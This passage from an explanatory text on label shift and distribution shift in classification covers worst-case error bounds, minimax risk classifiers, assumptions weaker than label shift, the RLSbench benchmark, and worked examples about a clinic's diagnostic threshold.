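which is the highest error anyone could have by always naming the most common class in a known population. As with the useless test, reaching this value may require choosing a label at random, for example if the share of positives could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. With ten classes of unknown proportions, a random guess guarantees an error of 0.9.

Assuming that the two bell curves stay the same lowers the risk the clinic can guarantee from 0.30 to 0.139, but small changes in the curves can cancel this gain. If both classes may move by ε in total variation, the classifier with the threshold of 1.42 guarantees a risk of at most 0.139 + ε, which is worse than 0.30 once ε exceeds 0.161. Shifting one bell curve sideways by 0.41 standard deviations moves it that far in total variation.

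In the earlier malware example, at least 70% of files are legitimate and the detector wrongly flags 2% of those. If attackers can rewrite their code without limit, the detector could miss all malware, so its error could reach 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.314. Accepting every file has an error of at most 0.30. A company would still keep its detector, because it catches malware from attackers who have not rewritten their code. Similarly, under 0-1 loss and a large enough change, "always negative" has a lower worst-case error than the clinic's test, but it would not detect any patients. If missing a positive has a much higher loss than a false alarm, the best rule that ignores the input may be "always positive", which is just as uninformative.

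### Minimax risk classifiers

Most users know more than the class proportions and less than the full distribution of inputs in each class. Minimax risk classifiers, which Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, introduced, use partial knowledge of this kind. The user chooses a list Φ(x, y) of numbers that describe a case and its class, and sets lower limits a and upper limits b for their averages. The uncertainty set contains every joint distribution p of inputs and classes with

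a ≤ E_p[Φ(x, y)] ≤ b

where E_p is the average under p. The classifier minimises the highest error over this set.

This framework can include the share of positives as the average of a number in Φ that is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. If Φ contains only such indicators, the user knows nothing about the inputs, so the best rule ignores them. The averages of other numbers in Φ can limit what the inputs in each class look like.

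For example, suppose the clinic accepts three limits:

- At most 30% of people are positive.
- At most 10% of negatives have readings above 1.42.
- At most half of positives have readings below 1.42.

The last limit can be written as a requirement that the average score be at most 0, where each positive scores ½ if its reading is below 1.42 and −½ otherwise, and each negative scores 0. Within these limits, the threshold of 1.42 has an error of at most 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22. No other rule guarantees a lower error, because the readings may contain no further information.

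This guarantee of 0.22 is weaker than the 0.139 under label shift but stronger than the 0.30 from proportions alone. It also holds for the milder disease, in which 47% of positives have readings below 1.42 and the error is 0.195. The calculation was easy to do by hand with two limits on error rates, but it needs a computer when there are thousands of features.

Mazuelas and colleagues show that solving a linear programme gives the best rule. The solution gives each number in Φ a weight, and the classifier uses the weighted sums to assign a probability to each label. The programme's optimal value is the guaranteed error. Further linear programmes give upper and lower limits on the error of any other classifier over the same set, so users can also audit an existing classifier this way.

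The limits usually come from confidence intervals that all hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Adding features shrinks the uncertainty set and widens the intervals only slightly. With 10,000 training cases and 95% confidence, the formula in the 2020 paper gives a margin of 0.018 for each of 20 indicators and 0.024 for each of 2,000.

These intervals describe the training population. A minimax risk classifier's guarantee automatically covers new cases from that population, but not cases from a shifted one. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, note that other estimates of the averages may be preferable when training and test distributions differ.

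Label shift in particular invalidates many of the usual limits on feature averages. A feature often combines a measurement with a class, such as "the reading if the person is positive, and 0 otherwise". Its average is the share of positives times their average reading, so if the share triples, the average triples too, even though the readings within each class are distributed as before. A user who expects the proportions to shift should limit the averages within each class, as in the clinic example, and set separate limits on the class proportions.

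In a related method, Farnia and Tse (2016, *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*) fix the distribution of inputs to match the data exactly and derive minimax rules for the set of distributions that meet this constraint. As Mazuelas and colleagues point out, with a finite sample this set does not contain the true distribution, so its worst case does not automatically bound the error on new cases.

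Computation has been a practical obstacle because the number of constraints in the standard formulation doubles with each additional class. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, solve the problem with a small set of constraints and features, then add those that the current solution violates. Their method was up to 10 times faster on large datasets and around 100 times faster with many classes. It makes larger problems feasible, but someone still has to justify the limits for the target population.

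### Assumptions weaker than label shift

Sometimes a class appears to change because its composition changes. Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains*, give the example of flu, which has different symptoms in children and adults. If an outbreak mainly affects schools, the average symptoms of flu patients differ from last year's, although they have not changed within either age group. The label shift assumption then holds within each group but not for the whole population.

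A clinic that records age can estimate the share of positives and correct the classifier separately for each age group. It then needs error rates for each group, so every estimate uses fewer cases. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues reduce this problem by training models on clusters of similar groups before adjusting them to each group.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) proposes a similar assumption for a chosen set of features z, which could include age. The probability of each class given z may change, but the distribution of the remaining features given the class and z stays the same. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) examines another broad assumption, factorizable joint shift. Here the ratio of the new to the old probability of each combination of input and class is the product of one factor that depends on the input and another that depends on the class. Factorizable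 joint shift includes both label shift and covariate shift. The paper also extends the EM algorithm for estimating class proportions, which was designed for a finite list of classes, to more general kinds of label.

None of these assumptions would cover the milder disease if it affected all positives in every group. Readings would then change among positives but not among negatives, and an input factor common to both classes cannot describe that change. A user who conditions on the wrong features has the same problem as one who wrongly assumes label shift.

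With labelled cases from both populations, a user can measure more general changes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) bounds the target error by the training error plus a term for changed inputs and a term for changed labels. Older bounds of this kind compare the two labelling rules at the same input, which is impossible for inputs that never occur in one of the populations. Chen and Xia instead match similar cases across the two populations and compare their labels. A clinic with only unlabelled target cases cannot estimate the term for changed labels, so it must still assume something about ε_k.

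### Is a correction worth trying when label shift is only roughly true?

Supporters of label-shift methods can argue that a wrong estimate may still improve the classifier, as it does for the milder disease. The table shows the errors when 30% of people are positive and the readings of those who are positive follow N(1.5,1).

| Classifier | Threshold | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Training classifier | 2.10 | 0.230 |
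| Corrected for the inversion estimate, 17% | 1.78 | 0.209 |
| Corrected for the maximum likelihood estimate, 21% | 1.67 | 0.203 |
| Corrected for the true share, 30% | 1.42 | 0.195 |
| Best possible for the new readings | 1.31 | 0.194 |

Correcting the threshold with the inversion estimate removes more than half of the avoidable error, even though the estimate is badly wrong. Using the maximum likelihood estimate removes about three-quarters. Both estimates are too low, but they move the threshold in the right direction.

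Under a different violation of label shift, the correction increases the error. When a cold raises readings among negatives to N(0.5,1) and the share of positives stays at 10%, the training classifier's error is 0.103. The extra false alarms raise the inversion estimate of the share of positives to 18%. Correcting for this estimate lowers the threshold to 1.77, although the best threshold for the new readings is 2.71, and raises the error to 0.132. The correction therefore adds 29 mistakes per 1,000 people, whereas it prevented 21 when the disease was milder.

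The largest body of evidence on how often each kind of violation occurs comes from *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for shifts in which both the class proportions and the classes change. *RLSbench* started with 56 pairs of source and target populations from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The inputs in each pair already differed in ways that seemed natural. The study then resampled the cases at several levels of severity, using random class proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, to produce 560 pairs in total. It trained more than 30,000 models.

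The study compared 13 methods for adapting a classifier with unlabelled target data. Some train a network to represent source and target cases in the same way, some train it on its own predictions for target cases, and others adjust a trained network during use. Many of these methods failed when class proportions shifted. For methods that match representations, one reason is that a perfect match gives some target cases the same representation as source cases of another class. If 10% of source cases and 30% of target cases are positive, this happens to at least a fifth of the target cases.

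*RLSbench* tested a remedy with two steps:

1. In each pass through the data, use the network's predicted labels to balance the classes in the target sample, and balance the source sample too.
2. After training, correct the classifier's outputs for an estimate of the target proportions.

This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions shifted strongly, and changed it by less than half a point when they did not shift. Reweighting the outputs slightly lowered the accuracy of some methods when the shift was small, as expected when the noise in an estimate is larger than the shift it corrects.

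The results support trying a correction, with some reservations. The gains of 2 to 10 points are measured against the same adaptation methods without the remedy, and part of them comes from balancing during training, so they do not show how much a simple correction would add to an ordinary classifier. The designers also chose populations in which the classes stayed recognisable, and deliberately created large changes in the proportions. In a deployment where the classes change a lot and the proportions hardly change, there is less room for the correction to help and a greater risk that it does harm. Networks have also grown much larger since 2023, and those trained on more varied data may be less sensitive to changes within a class.

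*RLSbench* describes its setting using a limit like ε_k on how far each class may move, measured by total variation or another distance, and acknowledges that such a limit is hard to verify. Its results concern accuracy on particular datasets, so they cannot establish this limit for a new population. A correction can therefore be a reasonable way to try to lower the average error even when its guarantee is worthless.

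A clinic can check whether the classes have changed before it applies a correction. Estimates that disagree across thresholds suggest a change, but the estimates can also agree when the classes have changed. A small labelled sample from the target population is more informative. With 50 confirmed positives, the clinic would usually be able to see a fall in the detection rate from 46% to 27%. Confirmed negatives would show the effect of the cold.

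The clinic can also use labelled target cases to restore a guarantee without any limit on ε_k, by measuring the new error rates directly. Suppose the rule with threshold 1.42 misses 47 of 100 positives drawn at random from the new population, and its false-alarm rate is still 0.077 in a large sample of negatives. At 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most about 0.56. If at most 30% of people are positive, the error is then at most 0.7 × 0.077 + 0.3 × 0.56, or about 0.22.
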